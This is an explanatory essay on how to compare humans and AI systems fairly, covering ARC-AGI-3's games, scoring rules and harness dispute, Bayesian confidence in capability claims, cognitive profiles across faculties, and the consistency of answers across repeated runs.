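Memory aids include notes, reminders on the screen and the chance to reread. A model usually has the whole question available as it answers, so people should be able to reread it too. In a test with many steps, the model may be at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between requests. Without that software, it was like a person who loses their notes after every move. But if the test is meant to measure memory, giving either side notes would defeat the purpose.

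A fair test gives people and language models tools that serve the same purpose, even if the tools differ. Giving both a programming tool would mainly help the model, because most adults couldn't use it, and a pencil would help only the people. If the model can run code to do arithmetic, people should have a calculator, unless the test measures arithmetic, in which case neither should have help.

The format of a test should give people and machines the same usable information. People see sharply only at the center of their vision, while a program can process a whole image at one resolution, so showing both the same image doesn't guarantee that they take in the same information. If a puzzle is meant to test reasoning rather than sight, a text version may be fairer to a model with poor vision. Researchers have compared models on both text and image versions of ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles.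 But people might find a grid of numbers much harder to read than colored squares, so giving them the text version too could be unfair.

People and machines should get the same number of attempts, scored the same way. A system with a 50 percent chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt will, on average, solve 87.5 percent of them at least once in three independent attempts. Comparing that figure with people's first answers would unfairly favor the system. Even when both get three attempts, a person remembers the earlier ones, while a restarted model keeps no record of them, so first attempts are usually the cleanest comparison. In an interactive game, one attempt can contain many moves, which is why ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions.

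Experimenters won't always agree on which version of a test is fair. They can vary the disputed condition, such as the time limit, for people and machines alike, and report every score. If people stay ahead under all the reasonable versions, the disagreement matters much less.

### A lifetime and a training corpus

Experimenters cannot match what people and machines learned before the experiment. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* argues that its comparison was fair in this respect. Its language model was trained on about 80 million words of the Italian Wikipedia, while children hear fewer than 30 million words in their first three years. The model's vocabulary was about as large as an adult's, and nested sentences are rare both in its training text and in ordinary language.

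That argument works only for a small model. Llama 2, one of the models in Hu and Frank's study, was trained on about 2 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need well over 100,000 years to hear that much language. But the child also sees and handles objects and gets answers from other people. Neither the model's experience nor the child's includes all of the other's, and there is no common unit for measuring both.

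Researchers can ignore a system's past learning if they only want to know whether it can solve a type of problem today, provided that it hasn't seen the questions. They need to consider past learning if they claim that people learn faster than machines, because comparing a person's six examples with a machine's million ignores what the person learned before the experiment. Inventing tasks that are new to both reduces the problem, but people and machines will still draw on different knowledge to solve them.

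### Help and coaching

The argument for adapting a test to the machine is that failures are hard to interpret. If a model fails a grammar test because it didn't understand the question, the score is a poor measure of its grammar. Psychologists already adapt tests for infants, and Firestone argues that machines should be treated the same way. Differences between machines and people are more convincing if they remain after fair adjustments.

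One argument against adapting tests is that it is hard to decide which demands are auxiliary. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. Understanding an unfamiliar question is auxiliary in a test of grammar, but part of what people mean by general intelligence. A system that needs an expert to rephrase every question doesn't have the general ability of a person who can manage without one. Adaptation can also make a test less useful for predicting performance at work, where there may be nobody to adapt the task.

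Helping a test subject can also turn into coaching. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to unconscious cues from the people watching. An experimenter who keeps rewriting a prompt until the model succeeds may similarly be supplying part of the answer.

Luck adds to the problem. Suppose a system has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If an experimenter tries ten prompts and reports the best result, the reported score will average about 70 percent. The extra 10 points come entirely from choosing the luckiest run, an advantage that people who took the test once did not have.

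Experimenters can adapt a test's instructions for a machine and still keep the comparison fair if they develop the prompt on separate practice questions, fix it before the test, and put as much work into making the instructions clear to people. They should also publish the machine's score with the original instructions. If a system gets 55 percent with those and 85 percent with the adapted ones, the higher score is better evidence of what it can do with suitable help, but users without that help are better guided by the lower one.

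## ARC-AGI-3: games new to people and machines

The 135 games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so people and machines both start as beginners. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released the games in March 2026. In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently someone picks up new skills rather than by how well they perform a particular task. The foundation applies this idea by counting the moves a player needs to finish a game they have never seen.

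### The games

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes each game as a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

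The games rely only on basic notions that psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide, one shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore depend less on culture than Jilk's garage-door question, although experience with video games probably still helps.

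To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The designers also had software play at random, and aimed for levels it would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the opening levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation is cautious because of its experience with ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on those puzzles, the prompt represented colors as numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning used the correct color names.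 The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

### The human study

The foundation tested people in person at a center in San Francisco, which largely prevented participants from using AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished, and got through about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game, and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and cut off at 30. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

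About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is still a 62 percent chance that at least two out of ten will.

In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 players of bp35 did, though ten of the 14 completed at least six of its nine levels.

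The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, apparently to collect more bonuses. This exclusion may be justified, but it can also remove people who gave up because they found the games hard. The foundation also seems to have used the same players to choose which games to keep and to set the baseline for how many moves a person needs, whereas Jilk's protocol would use a new group for the baseline.

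### How the score works

The score compares the machine's number of actions with a human baseline. An action is a key press, click or other input that affects the game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count. For each level the machine completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 earns 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1 percent. In an official test, however, the slower machine would earn nothing for the level, because the foundation saves money by stopping a model at five times the human baseline, here 50 actions. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished at the limit would earn only 4 percent. But a model that is stopped also can't try the later levels.

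Each level score is limited to 115 percent, according to ARC Prize's scoring documentation. The technical report's text gives the same limit, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132 percent. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

Here is an invented game with five levels, although the public games have between six and ten:

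| Level | Weight | Human actions | Machine actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4 and the weights to 15, so the machine scores 26.7 percent for the game, even though it completed four of the five levels. Another machine that completed all five, taking 19 actions on each, would score 27.7 percent. A reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell that only one machine had finished the game.

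Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. A machine that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficiently it plays.

A machine can earn a perfect score without matching the human baseline on every level, because very efficient play on one level can make up for poor play on another. In the five-level game, a machine that scored 115 percent on each of the first four levels would need only 70 percent on the last to reach 100 percent overall.

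### The change in the human baseline

At the launch in March, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and the maximum level score was 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score to 115 percent.

ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because of luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. A lucky player could set a baseline that an equally capable but unlucky player couldn't reach. With the higher limit, one poor level no longer rules out a perfect score.

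The median covers only the people who completed the level. If their number is even, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results, according to the documentation, so with four finishers it is the third-best result.

Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 15, 18 and 30 actions. The baseline used to be 10 and is now 15. A machine that takes 30 actions would have scored 11 percent under the old rule and scores 25 percent under the new one. For a machine that takes 15 actions, the score rises from 44 to 100 percent. The foundation reported that its changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, which is unsurprising for AI systems because most were completing very few levels.

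### Results from March to November 2026

The four leading models that the foundation tested in March all scored below 1 percent. They received the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation gave them no tools, although it can't rule out that a company's own servers supplied some. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly.

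| Date in 2026 | System | Score on semi-private games | Software around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | Below 1% | Official harness, no tools supplied |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness: the model keeps its own notes |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter: also preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories |
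| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The two harnesses came out of a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square only about 42 grids would fit. People needed about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33, and a model that took as many would lose the record of its first moves before finishing.

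GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Chollet replied that he accepted general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but accepted this as long as they clearly report their settings and costs. The foundation now labels the two kinds of result separately.

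In September the choice of harness affected the model's score more than the amount of reasoning did. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", far above its best score with the Standard harness. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

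ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. But Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second with that harness in the table above. The foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember their earlier reasoning.

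Neither harness supplies a tool for running code. In a separate test with such a tool, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to read the screen, simulate the game and search for a solution. The foundation doesn't treat that test as equivalent to the human one, because people couldn't run code and had no scratch pad.

Software written for these particular games can raise scores without making a model better at unfamiliar tasks. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99 percent with two Claude models and custom software. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, while the people didn't get a second chance.

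### Criticisms and replies

Some critics argue that people who sign up to solve puzzles aren't ordinary members of the public. The foundation replies that it didn't select anyone for skill or experience with puzzles, and that nobody mentioned ARC or AI testing to the participants. They also varied in age, education and occupation. Still, they all could get to a San Francisco test center and wanted to spend 90 minutes there for pay. The foundation calls them an "uncontrolled panel", so the results may not apply to adults in general.

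A stronger criticism is that the launch claim, that humans could solve 100 percent of the games while AI scored below 1 percent, compared two different measures. The human figure meant that at least two people had finished each game, whereas the AI figure measured efficiency against a very good player. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. The forum post *momom2's shortform* put the human average between 40 and 80 percent. Both estimates are rough, and OpenAI had an interest in the result, but they are consistent with people finishing only 42 percent of their attempts.

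The switch to a median baseline only partly addresses this criticism, because people who fail a level still don't count toward its baseline. A system can therefore beat the average participant with a score well below 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra probably did so even with the Standard harness, since its 62.7 percent came from the harder private games. But the systems that scored below 1 percent in March were far behind the average participant on any of these estimates.

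momom2 also objects to squaring the efficiency and giving later levels more weight, because the score then says little about systems far below human level. The foundation defends the squaring because a linear score would give half marks to a machine that used twice as many actions as a person. It wants a clearer separation between near-human play and trial and error. It gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes pass the early ones by luck. These are reasonable aims, but publishing the number of levels completed beside each score would answer much of the objection.

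The squaring may also have mattered less than critics expected. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It later found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. If that was already true in the spring, the low scores came mostly from unfinished levels rather than wasted moves.

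People and models also receive the game in different forms. People see colored squares, while models get the grid as text and reply with the name of an action, plus coordinates for a click. The foundation argues that this difference isn't what limits the models' scores. In a variant of one game, tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 with the official setup and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0 with both.

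The tr87 result shows that a model can succeed with text input, but the format may still hurt performance. The Duke harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have helped it read the grids. Testing the same model with both pictures and text, as researchers did with ConceptARC, would give better evidence of the format's effect.

The most basic disagreement is about what an action count measures. The foundation treats it as a measure of learning, because a player who understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to explore it. If an expert can finish a level in 8 moves and a newcomer takes 20, the 12 extra moves go to learning the game, including any mistakes. The score doesn't separate these from the 8 moves needed to carry out the solution, so a slow learner who then plays perfectly can get the same score as a quick learner who plays carelessly.

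Critics also object that the score counts moves but not the reasoning between them. A model can consider many possible moves before making one. People can think between moves too, but they had at most 30 minutes per game, and a typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. The foundation replies that action counts measure how much experience of a game a player needs, and that it reports the cost of computing separately. GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

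A low action count is also weaker evidence of learning if the machine has practiced on similar games. Even when the test games are private, a developer can generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the earlier ARC puzzles. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the rise since March came from better general learning and how much from practice with this kind of game.

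## From scores to a conclusion about ability

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about one kind of task, but readers usually want to know something broader about the system. Jilk's protocol uses scores to set a level of confidence in one broad claim, for example that a system matches people across the whole range of cognition. Burnell and colleagues use scores to build a profile that places the system among a sample of people on each of ten abilities.

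### Confidence in one claim

Jilk calls the protocol "broadly Bayesian". Bayes' rule is a formula for revising confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 15 percent means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

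Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a result is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the confidence stays the same.

Jilk suggests a starting confidence of 10 to 20 percent for a promising system but gives no probabilities for the results, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose confidence starts at 15 percent, and the system has a 90 percent chance of passing each challenge if the claim is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false.

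- After a pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The odds rise from 0.18 to 0.32, which is a confidence of about 24 percent.
- After a failure, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The odds fall to 0.035, which is a confidence of about 3 percent.

This fits Jilk's description of a moderate rise after a good result and a sharp drop after a bad one. A failure counts for more than a pass because a human-level system would rarely fail, while a weaker one would still pass half the time. With these numbers, one failure offsets nearly three passes.

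If the system passes five challenges in a row and the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.8, and all five together multiply them by about 18.9. Confidence rises from 15 percent to 24, 36, 51, 65 and finally 77 percent. A failure on the sixth challenge would lower it to 40 percent. The calculation already allows for some bad luck, since even if the claim were true, the system would fail at least one of five challenges about 41 percent of the time.

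### When the challenges are related

The figure of 77 percent depends on each challenge being an independent test. Suppose all five use the same kind of puzzle. A system that falls short of people might still pass the first one half the time, but once it has passed, it probably has a method that works on the others. If its chance of passing each later challenge is then 80 percent, the first pass has a ratio of 1.8, but each of the others has a ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Five passes now raise confidence to about 34 percent. If any system that passed the first challenge were certain to pass the rest, confidence would stay at the 24 percent reached after the first pass.

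Jilk's rule that different challengers write the questions should reduce this problem but can't remove it, because five challengers who grew up on the same brain-teasers may write very similar tests.

Related challenges can also miss a weakness. Jilk's main claim is about breadth as well as depth, so a single serious weakness would make it false. If a system can't count objects and one challenge in ten depends on counting, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five randomly chosen challenges will test it. Deliberately varying the abilities tested guards against this better than adding more challenges of the same kind.

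### Who sets the numbers

The starting confidence in Jilk's protocol depends partly on a judgment of the system's design and training. Jilk argues that such judgments are common in Bayesian work and don't make the whole protocol subjective. Still, people who start with different levels of confidence can end far apart. After the same five independent passes, a starting confidence of 1 percent would rise to 16 percent, and one of 50 percent would rise to 95 percent.

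Enough good evidence will bring these two people's estimates close together. Errors in the likelihoods are a more serious problem, because they recur with every challenge. If a skeptic thinks that a system below human level would pass 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, five passes raise confidence from 15 percent to only 24 percent, as much as one pass did before.

Experimenters can partly measure these likelihoods. They can estimate how often a human-level system would pass by checking how often individual people do, which also helps them choose a sensible pass mark. If a pass meant reaching the average human score, an ordinary person or a system exactly at human level would pass only about half the time. The pass mark therefore has to be somewhat below the average for the 90 percent figure to make sense. Jilk accepts that researchers still need to test whether the protocol is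 a fair stand-in for one bright, motivated person.

It is harder to estimate how often a system would pass if the claim were false. Experimenters could estimate this by testing older models that everyone agrees are weaker. But the claim is false both for a system far less able than people and for one that falls just short of them, and the second would pass nearly as often as a person. Five passes are therefore strong evidence that a system is not far less able than people, but only weak evidence that it matches them rather than falling just short.

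Experimenters should set the pass mark and the likelihoods before the test, then publish the combined likelihood ratio, 18.9 in the example, so readers can apply it to their own starting confidence. Jilk proposes that a skeptic who remains unconvinced by a long run of passes should write a set of viable questions on which the system does badly.

### A profile across ten faculties

A system at 77 percent confidence might have a specific weakness or might not be fully tested yet. Jilk expects researchers to look for patterns in the questions a system gets wrong, but the confidence figure doesn't show these patterns. Burnell and colleagues make them the main result.

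In their method, researchers test the system on a wide range of tasks, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and then compare the two sets of scores for each of ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound or text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
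| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills from experience or instruction |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding suitably |

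Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight faculties, so a weakness in, for example, reasoning will probably show up twice. Burnell and colleagues took the list of faculties from research on human cognition and call it a starting point. They expect that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack.

Burnell and colleagues want the human sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real work draws on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through schooling. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system that beats 70 of every 100 people is at the 70th percentile, and one at the 50th has reached the median.

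Burnell and colleagues interpret several possible profiles. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to state.

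Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would do it (assuming that scores follow bell curves). By this standard, most adults have a significant cognitive weakness, so how far a system falls below the median matters more than whether it does.

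A percentile doesn't directly show how far a system's score is from the human average. On a test where people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 5, a system that scores 75 is at about the 16th percentile. If the standard deviation were 20, the same score would be at about the 40th. A small flaw in something nearly everyone does well, such as recognizing common objects, can therefore put a system near the bottom of the human range. Publishing raw scores beside percentiles would let readers see both the size of the gap and the system's rank.

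### What an average hides

A single average of the ten percentiles can hide a serious weakness, though it would be easier to quote. If one system is at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 5th on memory, and another is at the 86th on all ten, both average 86. The first system would be a poor choice for managing a project over several months, because it would keep losing track of what had been agreed.

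Averaging can also hide differences within a faculty. For Burnell and colleagues, the memory faculty includes knowing facts, remembering particular events and remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the next trip to the store. A language model may know more facts than anyone in the human sample but have no record of yesterday's conversation. If researchers average its scores on these abilities, the profile will show ordinary memory even though the model is strong in one kind of memory and weak in another.

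Burnell and colleagues also admit that nobody has yet established how much a weakness in each faculty matters in practice. It seems obvious that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but less obvious what a low attention score means for a customer service agent. They therefore recommend testing a system on the actual work before using it.

The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 paper show hypothetical systems and hypothetical human scores. The researchers designed their Kaggle contest to produce tests for the five faculties where the gaps in testing were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with results due on June 1.

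In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used a different scheme to profile six existing AI systems on 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory and social understanding. Results varied more between capabilities than between model families. An employer choosing what to automate may therefore learn more from the profile of a typical model than from a ranking of brands. Prunty and colleagues left human profiles for future work, so their results don't show how the systems compare with people.

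### A single score for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) combine scores for ten parts of cognition into one number. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take the ten parts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organized. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people, and each part contributes up to 10 percent of the total.

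GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these scores now mainly show how quickly the technology was improving. Both models did well where knowledge mattered most but had severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing new long-term memories.

GPT-5's score of 57 percent means that it earned 57 of the 100 points available, not that it outperformed 57 percent of people. The remaining 43 points may be easier or harder to gain than the first 57. Because each part counts for a tenth, a system with full marks on nine parts and none on long-term memory storage would score 90 percent, although it could never learn a colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and a total of 100 percent would require full marks on every part. Below that, readers need the ten separate scores to know what the total means.

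Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier attempts that, in their view, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own method would provide those comparisons only after someone had tested a large, representative sample of people on every faculty, which is slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues could score two models in 2025 because their method requires much less.

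### Whether human tests suit machines

The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted rely on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, especially similar ones. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these links. If people who score high on vocabulary also tend to score high on general knowledge and reading, researchers using this method attribute the pattern to one verbal ability. A psychologist can then use a person's vocabulary score to make a reasonable guess about their reading.

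The same inference from score to ability may be wrong for a machine. Prunty and colleagues point out that human tests are designed for human adults, who share basic abilities that employers never test in job applicants, such as seeing a cluttered room and acting in it. AI systems have a different origin and design, so an examiner can't assume they have these abilities. The tests are also short and well known, so a model may have seen them in training.

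Researchers could run a factor analysis on the scores of many models instead of many people. But larger models trained on more text tend to improve at many things at once, so scores for arithmetic and poetry might rise together across models just because both depend on the size of the training budget. The factors can also be features of the tests rather than abilities. In the study of 56 benchmarks described earlier, scores depended more on which benchmark researchers used than on which kind of bias it was meant to measure.

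Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as a more informative way to calculate a score for each faculty. It estimates how able each person is and how difficult each question is, and places both on one scale. In its simplest form:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 percent if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 95 percent if it is three units higher. Because the calculation includes each question's difficulty, researchers can compare people who answered different questions.

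A single ability score only works if the questions that are harder for one respondent are also harder for another. Suppose that for people, counting mugs in a picture has a difficulty of 0 and a graduate chemistry question has a difficulty of 3. A model that answers half of such chemistry questions correctly should have an ability of 3, and should count the mugs correctly 95 percent of the time. If it counts them correctly only 70 percent of the time, no single score describes its performance on both tasks. Researchers can check for this problem by estimating the difficulty of each question separately for people and for machines, then looking for questions whose two estimates are far apart.

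Such checks need detailed human data, which researchers don't always have. Romero and colleagues used answers to 401 questions from ReliabilityBench, a test taken by 189 residents of the United States and Britain. The data included no information about individual participants, so the team couldn't form separate human reference groups and used the answers only to calibrate their scales.

Prunty and colleagues tried to avoid relying on human patterns of ability by starting from the questions. They wrote a scoring guide for each of their 18 capabilities, and an AI model used the guides to rate how much of each capability a question demands, from 0 to 5. The researchers then estimated the level of demand at which each system begins to fail. They compare this to measuring a high jumper. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85 percent of their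 jumps, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. They tested the method on simulated systems.

This doesn't assume that a system with good reasoning also has a good memory. But the ratings still depend on human ability, because Prunty and colleagues set the levels by an intuitive sense of how many people could meet each demand, from level 1, which most adults can meet, to level 5, which only a small minority can. If counting twelve overlapping objects is easy for people and hard for machines, it will be rated as easy, and a system's failures on it will look erratic. Using an AI model as the rater may also seem circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model only applies rules written by human experts, and that such ratings are known to agree well with experts' own.

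Psychologists usually judge a test's reliability by whether it gives consistent results across a population of different people. With a language model, as *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains, researchers often ask instead whether one system gives consistent results when they repeat or reword the test. The review found that some advanced models gave stable answers to personality questionnaires, but that small changes in wording or in the order of the options could shift a model's answers systematically. A single run may therefore misrepresent a system.

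### Consistency across repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Researchers can summarize several attempts in at least three ways: how often the model is right on one attempt, whether it is right at least once, and whether it is right every time. For a model with a 90 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts, the three measures come to 90, 99.99 and 66 percent.

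Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam around the last of these. They first identified basic skills to test, using 500 trial questions taken from sources such as social media posts about silly AI mistakes. They then wrote new questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. Each of these seed questions became the basis of a family of four. One question in the public set asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

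The finished exam has 136 families, 79 with images and 57 with text only. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The models had no web search and could not run code.

The five best models solved every family at least once, but averaged only 85.8 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. Weaker models were much less consistent, and the lowest of the 18 scored 18.6 percent by that standard. The share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, depending on the model. More time to reason helped much less with questions about images than with those about text and symbols.

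GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, the model would get all 16 right about 70 percent of the time. It got all 16 right 92.4 percent of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. The model is dependable on most simple questions but persistently weak on a few. This is better for users than random lapses would be, because they can learn which tasks to avoid.

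Repeated runs cannot replace new questions. Sixteen correct answers about one neon sign and its variants are related evidence, like the five similar challenges in the Bayesian example. They show that the system can reliably read colored letters, but add little evidence that it matches people in general.

Success on at least one of several attempts is weak evidence of an ability when guessing could easily explain it. Someone who guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question four times will be right at least once about 94 percent of the time. On questions with open answers, such as a list of five colors in order, luck is a much less likely explanation, so an occasional success is good evidence that the system has the ability but doesn't always use it.

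Agents have similar trouble with consistency. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that agents able to solve a task often fail when they try it again. Over 24 months, agents' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

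Human results for Humanity's First Exam are much more limited. According to Faisal, four people tried each seed question, and the final exam kept only questions that at least three of them answered correctly. These people averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Faisal mentions no test in which people answered the variants or repeated a question, so the 90.8 percent can't be compared with the models' 85.8 percent. The closest comparison is with the models' 96 to 98 percent on single attempts, which suggests that the best models made fewer mistakes than people did. This comparison is still rough, because the human figure covers only the seed questions, and those on which people did badly had been removed.

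If people had an independent 90.8 percent chance of getting each answer right, they would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be much higher, since people's errors also cluster on particular questions. But it would almost certainly be below the 100 percent that critics tend to assume when they mock a model for miscounting mugs.

To measure human consistency, researchers would have to keep people from repeating answers they remember. They could spread the variants of a question over several weeks and mix them with unrelated questions. A model that starts each attempt afresh needs no such precautions. People would also get tired or bored by the fourth variant, and researchers would have to decide whether a careless slip should count against them as it does against a machine.

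## Comparing patterns of answers

A person and a machine can be equally accurate but get different questions wrong. Becoming more accurate can even make a machine's answers less like people's. If most people mistake a bear's outline for a dog's, a machine that correctly labels it a bear scores higher for accuracy but gives a less typical answer.

Besides comparing total scores, researchers can check whether people and machines make mistakes on the same questions, whether they make similar judgments when there is no correct answer, or whether a judge can tell them apart.

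### Shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared human and machine vision with a measure called *error consistency*. Two respondents agree on a question, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate respondents will often agree by chance, so the formula corrects for that:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

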